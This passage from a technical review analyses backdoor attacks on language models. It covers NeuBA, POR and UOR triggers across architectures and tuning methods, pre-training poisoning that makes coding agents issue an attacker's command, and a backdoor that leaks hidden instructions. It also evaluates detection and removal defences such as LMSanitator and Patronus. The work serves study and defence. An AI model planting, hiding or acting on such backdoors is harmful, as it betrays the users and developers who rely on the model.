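| 2 | 4 | 94% | 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 8 | 90% | 6 | 82% |
| 5 | 8 | 83% | 6 | 74% |
| 10 | 16 | 81% | 15 | 79% |
| 14 | 16 | 69% | 15 | 67% |

By this measure, POR-2 lost about two points on Yahoo and DBpedia because of the missing vector, too few to explain UOR-G's leads of 52 and 41 points. On AG News the expected loss is eight points, about a third of POR-2's deficit. That loss also helps reconcile the result with the 95% average coverage that Shen and colleagues measured on AG News with all eight vectors.

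On the two tasks with the most labels, Yahoo and DBpedia, UOR-G's L-ASR was 76% and 75%, about what perfectly reliable triggers would score if they produced labels at random. Its large lead over POR-2 is mostly due to POR-2's poor results. In the earlier version, POR-2's T-ASR was 50% on Yahoo and 55% on DBpedia, so its triggers were weak as well as poorly spread. Testing POR-2 with UOR-G's searched words would show how much of this deficit is due to the words rather than the vectors.

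### Conflicting results for NeuBA

NeuBA looks almost harmless in the UOR experiments, but Zhang and colleagues reported success rates close to 100%. Some of the disagreement comes from how they measured success. For each random seed, they took the best of six triggers for each label, then averaged over five seeds. This measure is close to L-ASR and ignores weak triggers. The table averages their results over the two labels of each task and compares them with Du and colleagues' rerun in the earlier version.

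| Task | Zhang and colleagues, six triggers | Du and colleagues, three triggers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5% | 37.2% |
| OLID | 95.9% | 49.2% |
| Enron | 95.8% | 1.8% |

Three triggers are more likely than six to miss a label, so the smaller number of triggers could explain a score near 50%, but it cannot explain one of 1.8%. NeuBA's T-ASR on Enron in the rerun was 2.7%, against 1.5% for a clean model, so the backdoor was practically absent after fine-tuning. The number of insertions should have made the rerun more favourable to NeuBA. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a trigger three times instead of once, the average success rate for "negative" on SST-2 rose from 93.1% to 97.3%.

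The difference may come from how thoroughly each group trained the backdoor into the model. Zhang and colleagues used a large collection of books and processed about 6.4 million texts, while Du and colleagues used WikiText-2, which has only about two million words. If Du and colleagues also trained NeuBA on WikiText-2, their version may have been undertrained, in which case their comparison would understate how well the attack works.

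Undertraining cannot fully explain NeuBA's poor results, because the model its developers published also did poorly in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Its six triggers had an average success rate of only 31% when one trigger was inserted into each Amazon review.

An average of 31% can include a high score for the best trigger, and one of the six did succeed 98.7% of the time. But the second best succeeded only 29.8% of the time. Even if these two produced different labels, the L-ASR would be $(98.7+29.8)/2$, or about 64%, well below the figures that Zhang and colleagues published. The remaining gap may come from the task, since Amazon reviews average 99 words and SST-2 sentences only 23, so a trigger in a review has much more text to override.

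The published models do contain the backdoors. A separate research group, Wei and colleagues, examined two of the models and found 11 of the 12 backdoors that Zhang and colleagues had planted. The low success rates on Amazon reviews therefore probably come from what happens during and after fine-tuning, not from a failure to plant the backdoors.

NeuBA is an unreliable baseline because its score ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on who trains it and how they count successes. POR-2 is a more reliable one, although Du and colleagues' version lacked some of its vectors. Zhao and colleagues have since tested a defence against both POR and NeuBA, but three of them also worked on UOR, so their work is not an independent check on these baselines.

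## Other architectures, tuning methods and tasks

The results so far are for fine-tuned BERT. Du and colleagues also attacked XLNet and BART, which process text differently from BERT, tried two other ways of adapting BERT, and tested two tasks that are harder for an attacker to control than ordinary classification. UOR-G had the highest overall score for every architecture and tuning method, but its lead over UOR was usually smaller than on fine-tuned BERT.

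### How XLNet and BART differ from BERT

BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. XLNet, a model from 2019, instead learns to predict the words of a text in a random order $z$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\dots,x_{z_{t-1}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{z_t}$ is the $t$-th word in that order and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. For the text "The plot drags" and the order 3, 1, 2, XLNet predicts "drags" without any context, then "The" from "drags", then "plot" from the other two words. Because the order keeps changing, the model learns to use context from both sides.

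BART, from the same year, has an encoder that reads a text with passages missing and a decoder that writes out the original one token at a time. Each decoder token can draw on everything the encoder has read and on earlier decoder tokens, but not on later ones.

| | BERT | XLNet | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training exercise | fill in hidden words | predict words in random order | restore a damaged text |
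| Layers in the base version | 12 | 12 | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder |
| Output a classifier usually reads | CLS, at the start | CLS, at the end | last token of the decoder |

To classify a text with BART, the user feeds the text to both the encoder and the decoder. The classification head uses the decoder's output at the last token because only that token comes after the whole text.

The training objectives of POR and UOR need few changes for these models, because both rely on a frozen copy of the model rather than on its pre-training task. But the attacker has to target the output that the head will use, choose trigger words that suit the new tokenizer, and retrain the backdoor. POR reuses the same target vectors, while UOR learns new ones. Du and colleagues name only CLS as their target for classification, so it is unclear which of BART's outputs they attacked.

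They treat NeuBA as inapplicable to XLNet and BART, as do Zhao and colleagues, probably because NeuBA trains its backdoor alongside BERT's own pre-training task. POR has no such restriction. Zhao and colleagues planted 320 POR backdoors in eight families of models, including XLNet and BART, without failure, while four of their 120 attempts with NeuBA failed. These counts don't show how many backdoors survived fine-tuning.

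### Scores by architecture and tuning method

The universality score is again L-ASR averaged over the 50 labels of the 11 classification tasks. The table rounds the gains to whole points.

| Setting | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G | Gain from learning the vectors | Further gain from searching for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuning | 48.0 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 21 | 15 |
| BART, fine-tuning | 71.9 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 12 | 3 |
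| XLNet, fine-tuning | 50.7 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 15 | 6 |
| BERT, p-tuning | 52.5 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 7 | 8 |
| BERT, prompt-tuning | 65.6 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 15 | 1 |

The three attacks rank in the same order in every row, which is good evidence that learning the vectors helps in general. Searching for trigger words helped most on fine-tuned BERT and hardly at all with prompt-tuning.

BART was the most vulnerable of the three architectures. Compared with its score on BERT, POR-2 scored 24 points higher on BART and slightly higher on XLNet. This counts against the argument that fixed vectors work on one model and fail on others, at least for these three. On BART, POR-2 even beat UOR on SST-5, by 99% to 80%.

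The XLNet results conflict with earlier ones. Shen and colleagues found XLNet the easiest of five architectures to attack, since inserting a trigger once almost always flipped the model's prediction on an Amazon review. Du and colleagues inserted each trigger three times, yet POR-2's triggers worked on only 34% of IMDB reviews and 28% of Enron emails. Length may explain part of the gap, since these texts are about three times as long as the Amazon reviews, but the triggers also worked on only 59% of the short sentences in SST-2.

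The difference is more likely to come from how thoroughly each group planted the backdoor than from the choice of trigger words, because one of Du and colleagues' three triggers was also the stronger of the two that Shen and colleagues used. Du and colleagues used separate poisoned models for tests with three, six and 15 triggers, and the XLNet model with 15 POR-2 triggers did much better, with a T-ASR of 80% on Yahoo and 84% on DBpedia. XLNet's low score may therefore be due as much to a few poor training runs as to its architecture.

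### The failure on XLNet with DBpedia

UOR-G's worst result came from XLNet on DBpedia. The table compares DBpedia with Yahoo, the other task with many labels. "Coverage" in the table means ALC, and these tests use a threshold of 90% for it instead of 75%.

| Attack on XLNet | Yahoo: T-ASR | Yahoo: L-ASR | Yahoo: coverage | DBpedia: T-ASR | DBpedia: L-ASR | DBpedia: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
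| POR-2 | 80% | 60% | 30% | 84% | 50% | 43% |
| UOR | 63% | 61% | 30% | 89% | 53% | 43% |
| UOR-G | 74% | 71% | 50% | 46% | 39% | 14% |

On DBpedia, UOR-G reliably reached two of the 14 labels, while UOR and POR-2 each reached six. UOR-G's low T-ASR shows that its triggers often failed to produce any consistent label, so poor spacing of the vectors was not the only problem. The same 15 searched words did better than the hand-picked ones on Yahoo, which suggests that something in the DBpedia data or training run weakened the searched words.

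The choice of triggers may explain this. The search on XLNet chose several endings of Slavic surnames and some words from military and political history. Both are common in encyclopaedia entries, so fine-tuning on DBpedia may have exposed the model to the triggers in clean texts and weakened their link to the target representations. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple check would be to count how often each trigger's tokens occur in the two training sets.

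DBpedia also has a large effect on XLNet's overall score, because it supplies 14 of the 50 labels. Without it, UOR scores 70.0 on XLNet and UOR-G scores 83.3, so the word search adds about 13 points. The gain on BERT without DBpedia is about the same.

On XLNet, no attack had an L-ASR above 50% on Lingspam, so an attacker could not reliably produce both "spam" and "not spam". On Enron, the best attack was POR-1, which uses a staircase of fixed vectors, with 87%, compared with 74% for UOR-G.

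### P-tuning and prompt-tuning

P-tuning and prompt-tuning both add trained vectors to the input, and a backdoor should survive them better than fine-tuning if the model's own weights stay frozen. The prompt-tuning results mostly fit this. POR-2 scored 18 points higher than with fine-tuning and UOR 12 points higher, although UOR-G scored about two points lower. But p-tuning lowered UOR's score by ten points and UOR-G's by 16.

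The p-tuning experiments may have trained BERT's weights as well. Du and colleagues do not mention freezing them for either p-tuning or prompt-tuning. Freezing would be expected to make a small model less accurate, and compared with fine-tuning, the clean model lost accuracy with prompt-tuning but barely any with p-tuning. Its average accuracy over the 11 tasks was 86.7% with fine-tuning, 86.2% with p-tuning and 84.0% with prompt-tuning. On Yelp, the figures were 65.0%, 63.5% and 56.5%.

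If so, p-tuning did not protect the backdoor from forgetting, and the added vectors changed where the user's training put the boundary between labels. UOR's three triggers reached both labels on only two of the six two-label tasks, while UOR-G's did so on five. Fixed vectors did best on two tasks. On IMDB, POR-2 had an L-ASR of 99.8%, compared with 93.4% for UOR-G and 50.0% for UOR. On Yelp, POR-2 reached all five labels and had an L-ASR of 98%, compared with 84% for UOR-G.

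Prompt-tuning made the backdoor more effective but also easier to notice. On SST-5, the model with UOR-G was 39.6% accurate on clean text, compared with 47.4% for an unmodified BERT. On Yelp, UOR reduced accuracy from 56.5% to 49.7%. With fine-tuning, the losses never exceeded 1.5 points. One plausible reason is that planting a backdoor slightly damages the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning all the weights would repair this damage, but prompt-tuning would not, because it keeps them frozen. To notice the loss, however, a user would have to compare the model with a clean one.

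The published prompt-tuning score for UOR-G, 81.9, matches the task results only if the L-ASR on SST-5 was 60%. The detailed results give 73.2%, which would make the overall score 83.3. The 60% figure is more likely, because all six triggers reportedly worked every time and reached three of the five labels.

Kim and colleagues tested UOR with hand-picked triggers on BERT and RoBERTa, using three tuning methods that freeze the original weights: LoRA; prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer; and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the model's own. After they tuned a poisoned RoBERTa on SST-2 with adapters, its outputs for triggered texts were still very similar to those before tuning, especially in the upper layers. This is independent evidence that UOR's learned representations persist in a frozen model, but it doesn't show how many labels they reach.

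The same experiments cast more doubt on Du and colleagues' version of NeuBA, which scored 17.2 with prompt-tuning. In Kim and colleagues' frozen RoBERTa models, at least one of NeuBA's six triggers caused an error on 98% to 100% of the texts, and attacks on a specific label had an average success rate between 66% and 97%. The gap is too large to be explained only by the difference in measures.

Freezing the weights preserves some backdoors better than others. BadPre scrambles the model's representations without tying them to target vectors. When Kim and colleagues tested it on a hate-speech task, it caused errors on 98% of the texts with adapters, 63% with LoRA and 19% with prefix-tuning.

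### Multiple choice

Du and colleagues also tested UOR on Swag, a set of questions in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description. They planted six triggers aimed at CLS and measured both untargeted attacks, which succeed if the trigger causes any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which succeed if it makes the model choose a particular option.

| | Clean BERT | UOR | UOR-G |
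|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 37.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| Targeted success | 6.7% | 23.8% | 33.9% |

Both attacks did much worse here than on ordinary classification, and the way BERT handles multiple choice helps explain why. The model reads the description four times, each time with a different ending, and produces four representations $C_1,\dots,C_4$. The head has a single row of weights $w$ and turns the four scores into probabilities:

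$$p_i=\frac{\exp(w\cdot C_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(w\cdot C_j)}$$

A four-topic classifier has a region of the output space for each topic. In a multiple-choice task, the head scores every option with the same weights, so no region corresponds to "option B". Spreading the triggers' vectors evenly over the space therefore cannot give the attacker one trigger per option.

If the trigger is in the shared description and the backdoor works perfectly, all four representations equal the same vector $V$, so the options get equal scores and a probability of 25% each. The model would then answer at random. It would be wrong 75% of the time and would choose any particular wrong option 25% of the time.

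If the trigger is only in one ending, that ending's score becomes $w\cdot V$, and the model compares it with the ordinary scores of the other endings. Suppose the four endings score 3, 1, 0 and −1, and $w\cdot V=2$. Adding the trigger to the fourth ending raises its score from −1 to 2, but the model still picks the first ending. The attacker needs a $V$ that the head scores higher than almost any sensible ending, and the contrastive loss doesn't help produce one.

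Du and colleagues do not specify where they inserted the triggers. UOR's 23.8% is close to chance, so its triggers may have disrupted the model's answers without controlling them. UOR-G's 33.9% suggests some control, though it still fails about two times in three.

### Entity recognition

The second hard task was CoNLL 2003, in which the model gives every token one of nine labels. As before, the goal of UOR is to make the model label the trigger word itself as a name. Du and colleagues used six triggers that a model would normally label as ordinary words.

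| | Clean BERT | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-ASR | 64.6% | 81.4% | 91.0% |
| L-ASR | 18.5% | 25.5% | 33.3% |
| F1 score on clean text | 88.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% |

The backdoors hardly affected the F1 score, which combines the share of real names that the model finds with the share of its reported names that are correct. The high T-ASR means little here, because a clean model also labels a given odd word fairly consistently and so scores 64.6%. L-ASR is more informative. An attack that reached three of the nine labels every time would score 33.3%, and Du and colleagues report that UOR-G's six triggers reached three classes of name.

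Six triggers could have reached six labels, but half were redundant. Du and colleagues accept that reliable targeted attacks on both tasks remain an open problem and suggest that these attacks may need task-specific methods.

### GPT-Neo as a classifier

Most current language models use only a decoder. Each token's output then depends on that token and the ones before it:

$$h_i=f(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

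In a left-to-right language model, a trigger in the middle of a text cannot affect the output of the first token, so a backdoor that targets that output would fail. Classifiers built on these models normally use the output of the last token, which can depend on the whole text.

Zhao and colleagues tested three of the older attacks on GPT-Neo, a 2021 decoder-only model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as BERT. They planted the backdoors, fine-tuned the model with a new classification head and measured the attacks' success rates before applying any defence.

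| Task | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (toxic language) | 95.3% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| AG News (topics) | 93.7% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 95.8% | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Enron (spam) | 51.2% | 42.5% | 39.9% |

Fixed output representations evidently work in a decoder-only model, and accuracy on clean text stayed within about 1.2 points of the reported baseline. NeuBA succeeded far more often here than in Zhao and colleagues' own tests on BERT, where it succeeded 24% to 35% of the time on these four tasks. Enron was also hard for all three attacks on BERT, so the lower figures for Enron are probably due to the task.

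The baseline figures for the clean GPT-Neo may be wrong. All eight, four accuracies and four success rates, match to two decimal places the figures that the same paper gives for a clean BERT in another experiment. Two different models would almost never match so exactly, so one set is probably a copy of the other. This hardly affects the main finding, because no working classifier would make the mistakes in the table by accident, but it leaves the exact loss of accuracy on clean text uncertain.

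Zhao and colleagues did not test UOR on GPT-Neo or report how many labels the triggers reached. They extended the POR-1 test to bge-large-en-v1.5, an embedding model that developers mainly use to turn texts into vectors for search. With a classification head added, its triggers succeeded between 79% and 100% of the time on ten tasks. Search systems usually compare the vectors directly, without a classification head, so this result doesn't show how the backdoor would affect them.

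### When there is no new head

A model that generates text already has a final layer, and users normally keep it. This layer has one row of weights $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, and turns the last output representation $h$ into a probability for every possible next token:

$$p(w)=\frac{\exp(u_w\cdot h)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(u_{w'}\cdot h)}$$

UOR spreads its vectors out because the attacker cannot know how the user's head will label them. With a generative model, the attacker can inspect the final layer before publishing the model and calculate which token a given vector would produce. But if the trigger forced $h$ to the same $V$ at every step, the model would produce the same probabilities each time and probably repeat one token. To produce a harmful sentence or command, the model must have a different representation for each token.

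The method might carry over more directly when a user classifies texts by asking a generative model to answer with a word. Suppose that the system compares only the scores for "good" and "bad". The model's answer then depends on the sign of

$$(u_{\text{good}}-u_{\text{bad}})\cdot V$$

which has the same form as the score of a two-label head. Several well-separated vectors might then reach both answers, even if the attacker had not guessed the user's words. But if the model can answer with any of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, a few evenly spaced vectors are unlikely to land on the user's label words.

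There appears to be no published test of either form of UOR on a model that generates text. Kim and colleagues' independent test used only encoders, and the SynGhost experiments did not cover generation.

### Backdoors from poisoned pre-training text

In recent research on generative models, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the harmful behaviour in advance and gets suitable text into the pre-training data. These studies do not test UOR's method, because they do not tie the trigger to a chosen or learned output vector. They do address whether a backdoor from pre-training survives everything developers do to the model afterwards, which matters for both kinds of attack.

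In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out command-line tasks, using three stages of clean training: supervised examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The table shows how often the finished agents issued the attacker's command. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

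| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests | Rare string planted in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later stages barely weakened the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and poisoning did not measurably reduce their general ability. When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, though they ran this test only once.

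These percentages are not comparable with UOR's, because they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^{32}$, so a result of 92.7% requires an average $q$ of only about 8%. The true average may be higher if some prompts are much more vulnerable than others. Even a success rate of 8% per attempt is dangerous in an agent that many people use many times a day.

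The natural trigger's advantage is surprising because attackers in the BERT work generally chose rare words. The rise with model size is worrying, but three models of up to 4 billion parameters give little basis for predicting how the largest current systems would behave. The researchers note that their backdoor produces a fixed command, and that it is unknown whether more flexible behaviour would persist equally well.

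Studies that planted backdoors during fine-tuning, a later point of entry, give mixed results on persistence:

- In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor in a coding agent with 9 billion parameters had a success rate of 84.1%. After 22 steps of reinforcement learning the rate was 83.8%, even though the same training restored most or all of the ability that the agent had lost when the researchers planted the backdoor.
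- *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. Its success rate dropped to about 40% after fine-tuning on AG News, while the model's accuracy on news topics was almost the same as a clean model's.
- *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning weakened a backdoor that made a model output a long text chosen by the attacker.

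Generative models can therefore lose backdoors, as BERT can. These studies differ too much in their attacks, models and later training to show which factor determines whether a backdoor lasts.

A backdoor from pre-training can also reuse parts of the model that already serve another purpose. In the models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, the attention heads for the language-switching trigger overlap with those for the output language, with a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The most important shared head's outputs for the trigger also resembled its outputs for ordinary text in the new language, to a degree that varied by model and language (cosine similarity 0.13 to 0.80).

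Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, which supports the view that the heads serve both functions. In the two larger models, however, disabling them had no significant effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that it became a default language.

This kind of trigger activates an ability the model already has. Backdoors like POR and UOR instead move the output representation to a region that ordinary text rarely or never reaches, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found in BERT, almost at right angles to the representations of clean texts. A detector that searches for abnormal representations may therefore miss a backdoor that works through normal ones. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of a model.

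## Detecting the backdoor and removing it

Several general-purpose defences can be used without knowing how a task-agnostic backdoor works. Some remove odd words from the input and others delete or reset parts of the network, but against POR they leave much of the backdoor working. Later defences do better by searching the model for the abnormal output vectors or the words that produce them.

### Removing odd words

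ONION, a filter from 2021, exploits the fact that a rare word dropped into a sentence makes the text harder to predict. It measures this with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text and $p$ is the probability that a separate language model gives to each word. The suspicion score of a word is the fall in perplexity when the filter leaves that word out:

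$$s_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x\text{ without }w_i)$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose "The acting is dax superb" has a perplexity of 900, which falls to 150 without the invented word "dax". The score of "dax" is 750, and the filter deletes it. But removing "glacial" from "The pacing is glacial" might also lower the perplexity, from 200 to 120. With a threshold of 50, the filter would delete "glacial", the only word that shows the reviewer's opinion.

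Zhao and colleagues found severe damage of this kind on SST-2 when they tested ONION on backdoored BERT models. ONION reduced the success rate of POR-1 from 100% to 61%, but accuracy on clean sentences also fell, from 92% to 79%. On the Enron emails, which are longer and rarely depend on a single word, accuracy fell by only about one point.

Other groups found ONION less harmful. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, a BadNets attack on SST-2 had a success rate of 14% after ONION was applied, and the model's accuracy was 93%. Wei and colleagues tried a simplified version that deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points over four settings. A different threshold cannot explain the whole disagreement, because a stricter filter should lower both the success rate and the accuracy, whereas Zhao and colleagues' version had a higher success rate and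 lower accuracy. The groups also used different attacks and triggers.

### Pruning and resetting

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean texts, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. It would be ideal against the toy unit that detected a trigger, because that unit had an activation of zero on every clean text. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the NeuBA attack, considered pruning a promising defence against it.

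The tests by Zhao and colleagues support that view for NeuBA but not for POR. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, where the rate for a clean BERT is 8%.

| Defence | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | Accuracy with POR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 100% | 92.1% |
| ONION | 45% | 61% | 58% | 78.9% |
| Pruning | 15% | 48% | 60% | 91.3% |
| Resetting the top layers | 40% | 99% | 100% | 92.3% |

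Pruning also gave inconsistent results. It reduced POR-1's success rate from 98% to 3% on Lingspam, but only from 100% to 98% on OLID, the set of offensive posts. One likely reason for the failures is that the trigger and ordinary text activate some of the same neurons, which pruning keeps because they are active on clean inputs.

Resetting replaces the top layers' weights with random values before fine-tuning. It halved NeuBA's success rate on SST-2 and had almost no effect on POR. These results match the earlier reset experiments on NeuBA and UOR.

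RECIPE, the strongest of the older defences in this comparison, continues pre-training on a small amount of clean text while penalising large weights. It reduced attack success rates on SST-2 to between 14% and 25%, but POR-2 still succeeded more than half the time on OLID and SST-5, compared with 31% and 25% for a clean model.

### Looking for a word that dominates

X-GRAAD, the method in *Unmasking Backdoors*, inspects each incoming text for a word with too much influence on the result. For every token $k$ it computes two quantities. The first, $a_k$, is the total attention that the token receives from all tokens, averaged over every layer and attention head. The second, $g_k$, is the length of the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the token's embedding, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to that token. With $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ as the averages over the text,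 the token's score and the text's score are

$$\text{score}_k=(a_k-\bar a)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},\qquad \psi(x)=\max_k\,\text{score}_k$$

Each token distributes attention weights that add up to 1, so $\bar a$ is always 1. The table shows the calculation for an invented text of four tokens.

| Token | Attention received | Gradient length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| film | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.13 |
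| dax | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.93 |
| though | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.13 |

If $\psi(x)$ exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD changes or inserts one or two characters in the highest-scoring words so that they no longer match the trigger, then classifies the text again. For most models, the threshold is the value that 5% of clean texts exceed. For ALBERT, it has to be low enough that 35% of clean texts exceed it.

In published tests on SST-2, X-GRAAD reduced the success rate of BadPre, the task-agnostic attack that scrambles the model's outputs, to 0.3%, compared with 20.8% for ONION and 99.1% for fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy with X-GRAAD was 92.2%. The 0.3% is far below the 8% that Zhao and colleagues measured for a clean BERT, so the two papers may not count successes in the same way.

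X-GRAAD did much worse when Zhao and colleagues tried it on attacks that its developers had not tested. On SST-2, POR-1 and POR-2 still succeeded 90% of the time, and NeuBA 57%. Some attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. NeuBA's success rate on Lingspam, for example, rose from 41% to 65%. Differences between training runs or in the implementation may therefore account for part of the result, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain the failure. X-GRAAD's developers also found weaknesses. On AG News, a BadNets backdoor in DeBERTa still worked 48.5% of the time, while ONION reduced that rate to 3.9%.

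### LMSanitator: recovering the output vector

Many older detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a phrase that pushes every text to one label, which works badly for task-agnostic backdoors. When Wei and colleagues ran one of the best such detectors, PICCOLO, on 12 models with POR backdoors, it recovered no true triggers. The few phrases it found were ordinary adversarial examples.

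LMSanitator searches for the attacker's output vector instead of the trigger word. The defender does not need to know which word produces the vector, so the search can use any embeddings, including ones that match no word. This removes the main obstacle to gradient descent on text, which is that words are discrete.

The defender needs about 2,000 clean sentences and two copies of the suspect model, both frozen. One copy processes the sentences as they are. For the other, LMSanitator inserts seven trainable vectors $p$ at a random place among the embeddings of each sentence. It then adjusts $p$ to minimise

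$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D+\lambda_{div}\mathcal{L}_{div}+\lambda_P\mathcal{L}_P,\qquad \mathcal{L}_D=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus p),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x\oplus p$ is the sentence with the vectors inserted. The distance loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ falls as the inserted vectors move the output away from its normal position. The path loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is meant to steer the search away from vectors it has already found.

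The diversity loss $\mathcal{L}_{div}$ falls as the outputs for different sentences become more similar. It is the negative of the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a quantity is shared out. LMSanitator computes it for each entry of the output across a batch of 32 sentences. If an entry has the same value for all 32, the shares are equal and the entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln 32=3.466$. LMSanitator normally requires an entropy of at least 3.446, so it accepts a vector only if the outputs are nearly identical.

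A single search often fails because the loss is almost flat over most of the space. On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, only about one attempt in 20 succeeded. LMSanitator therefore restarts from many positions. It takes large steps at first and cuts their size by a factor of 100 once it reaches a steep gradient. Without this change, the search in RoBERTa-base hardly ever found a planted vector.

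A filtering step then discards false candidates. Some arise because the inserted vectors have values outside the range of any real embedding, which can produce strange outputs even in a clean model. Others produce outputs far from the normal one, but these outputs vary from sentence to sentence, whereas a backdoor gives different sentences nearly the same output. If any candidate remains after 30 restarts, LMSanitator reports a backdoor.

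### How well the search for vectors works

Wei and colleagues tested 480 clean and 480 backdoored models. The attacks were NeuBA, POR, a version of POR that changes the outputs of all tokens, and BToP, which targets the output at a masked word. Overall accuracy was 92.8%, but it varied with the model.

| Model | False alarms among 120 clean models | Missed among 120 backdoored models | Accuracy |
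|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 5 | 98.0% |
| BERT-large | 8 | 8 | 93.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 0 | 94.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 8 | 27 | 85.4% |

The search missed ordinary POR backdoors only twice in 120 models. Nearly all the other misses involved NeuBA or the all-token version of POR, and most of those occurred in RoBERTa-large. The search evidently becomes harder in larger models, which is a concern because all four model types tested are small by current standards. Wei and colleagues recommend more restarts for large models.

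After an alarm, the defender can run a longer search for all the planted vectors. With 1,000 restarts, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 vectors in 42 models from six families. It also found vectors that nobody had planted, which were mixtures, such as the output the model gives when two triggers occur in the same text.

### Monitoring a frozen model

A user who still wants to use the model can compare its output for each incoming text with the recovered vectors. Wei and colleagues compare only the signs. If $F$ is the output, $v$ a recovered vector and $d$ the number of entries, the monitor counts

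$$N_{match}=\sum_{n=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(F_n)=\operatorname{sign}(v_n)\big]$$

and raises an alarm if more than 80% of the signs agree, which means at least 615 of 768. It then deletes one word at a time, followed by longer runs of words if necessary, until the alarm stops. The system classifies the text that remains, so a spam filter could still process a message with a trigger in it.

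Wei and colleagues calculate that the monitor would reject a clean text with a probability of about $10^{-66}$ if each sign were an independent coin toss. That figure is unrealistic because the entries of a model's output are not independent. Clean texts typically matched on fewer than 70% of signs, but even 70% would be 11 standard deviations above the average for coin tosses, so the coin-toss model is wrong if clean texts come anywhere near it. The measured gap between clean and triggered texts is better evidence that the monitor can tell them apart. Triggered texts usually matched on more than 90% of signs, and the monitor rejected no clean texts in the four settings that Wei and colleagues examined closely.

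The monitor worked well on most prompt-tuned models. It reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in 50 of 72 combinations of attack, model and task, and below 1% in 40. It did worst against NeuBA, whose success rate on a BERT-base model tuned on Yelp fell only from 81% to 37%. For these tests, however, Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed. They argue that this is fair because an attacker cannot know which vectors a defender has found, but the results show only how the monitor performs with a complete list.

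Monitoring also requires the model's weights to stay frozen, because fine-tuning moves the triggered outputs away from the recovered vectors.

### Patronus: recovering the words

Zhao and colleagues designed Patronus to search for the trigger words, which stay the same after fine-tuning. It uses the same contrastive loss that the UOR attack minimises in training and the same first-order estimate that the UOR-G attack uses to choose words. Patronus keeps the weights fixed and looks for words that already behave like triggers, whereas the attacker changes the weights to make chosen words behave that way.

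It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- Adding a trigger moves a text's representation far from where it was.
- Different texts with the same trigger have almost the same representation.
- Texts with different triggers have clearly different representations.

All three lower the contrastive loss. Take the example with three triggers, two texts and a temperature of 0.5, in which a triggered text in a clean BERT had a loss of about 2.26. In the backdoored BERT, the cosine similarity was 0.99 between texts with the same trigger and 0.08 between clean and triggered texts. If the different triggers' vectors are at right angles, the loss for the true triggers is

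$$-\ln\frac{e^{0.99/0.5}}{e^{0.99/0.5}+2e^{0.08/0.5}+4e^{0}}=0.63$$

No ordinary words should bring it nearly so low, so the search has a clear target.

Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts each into copies of some clean texts. It uses the gradient to shortlist five replacements for each word, then runs a beam search of width 3 to search for the best combination. Each round ends after three updates. The next round excludes the triggers already found, since the defender does not know how many the attacker planted. Patronus runs five rounds by default.

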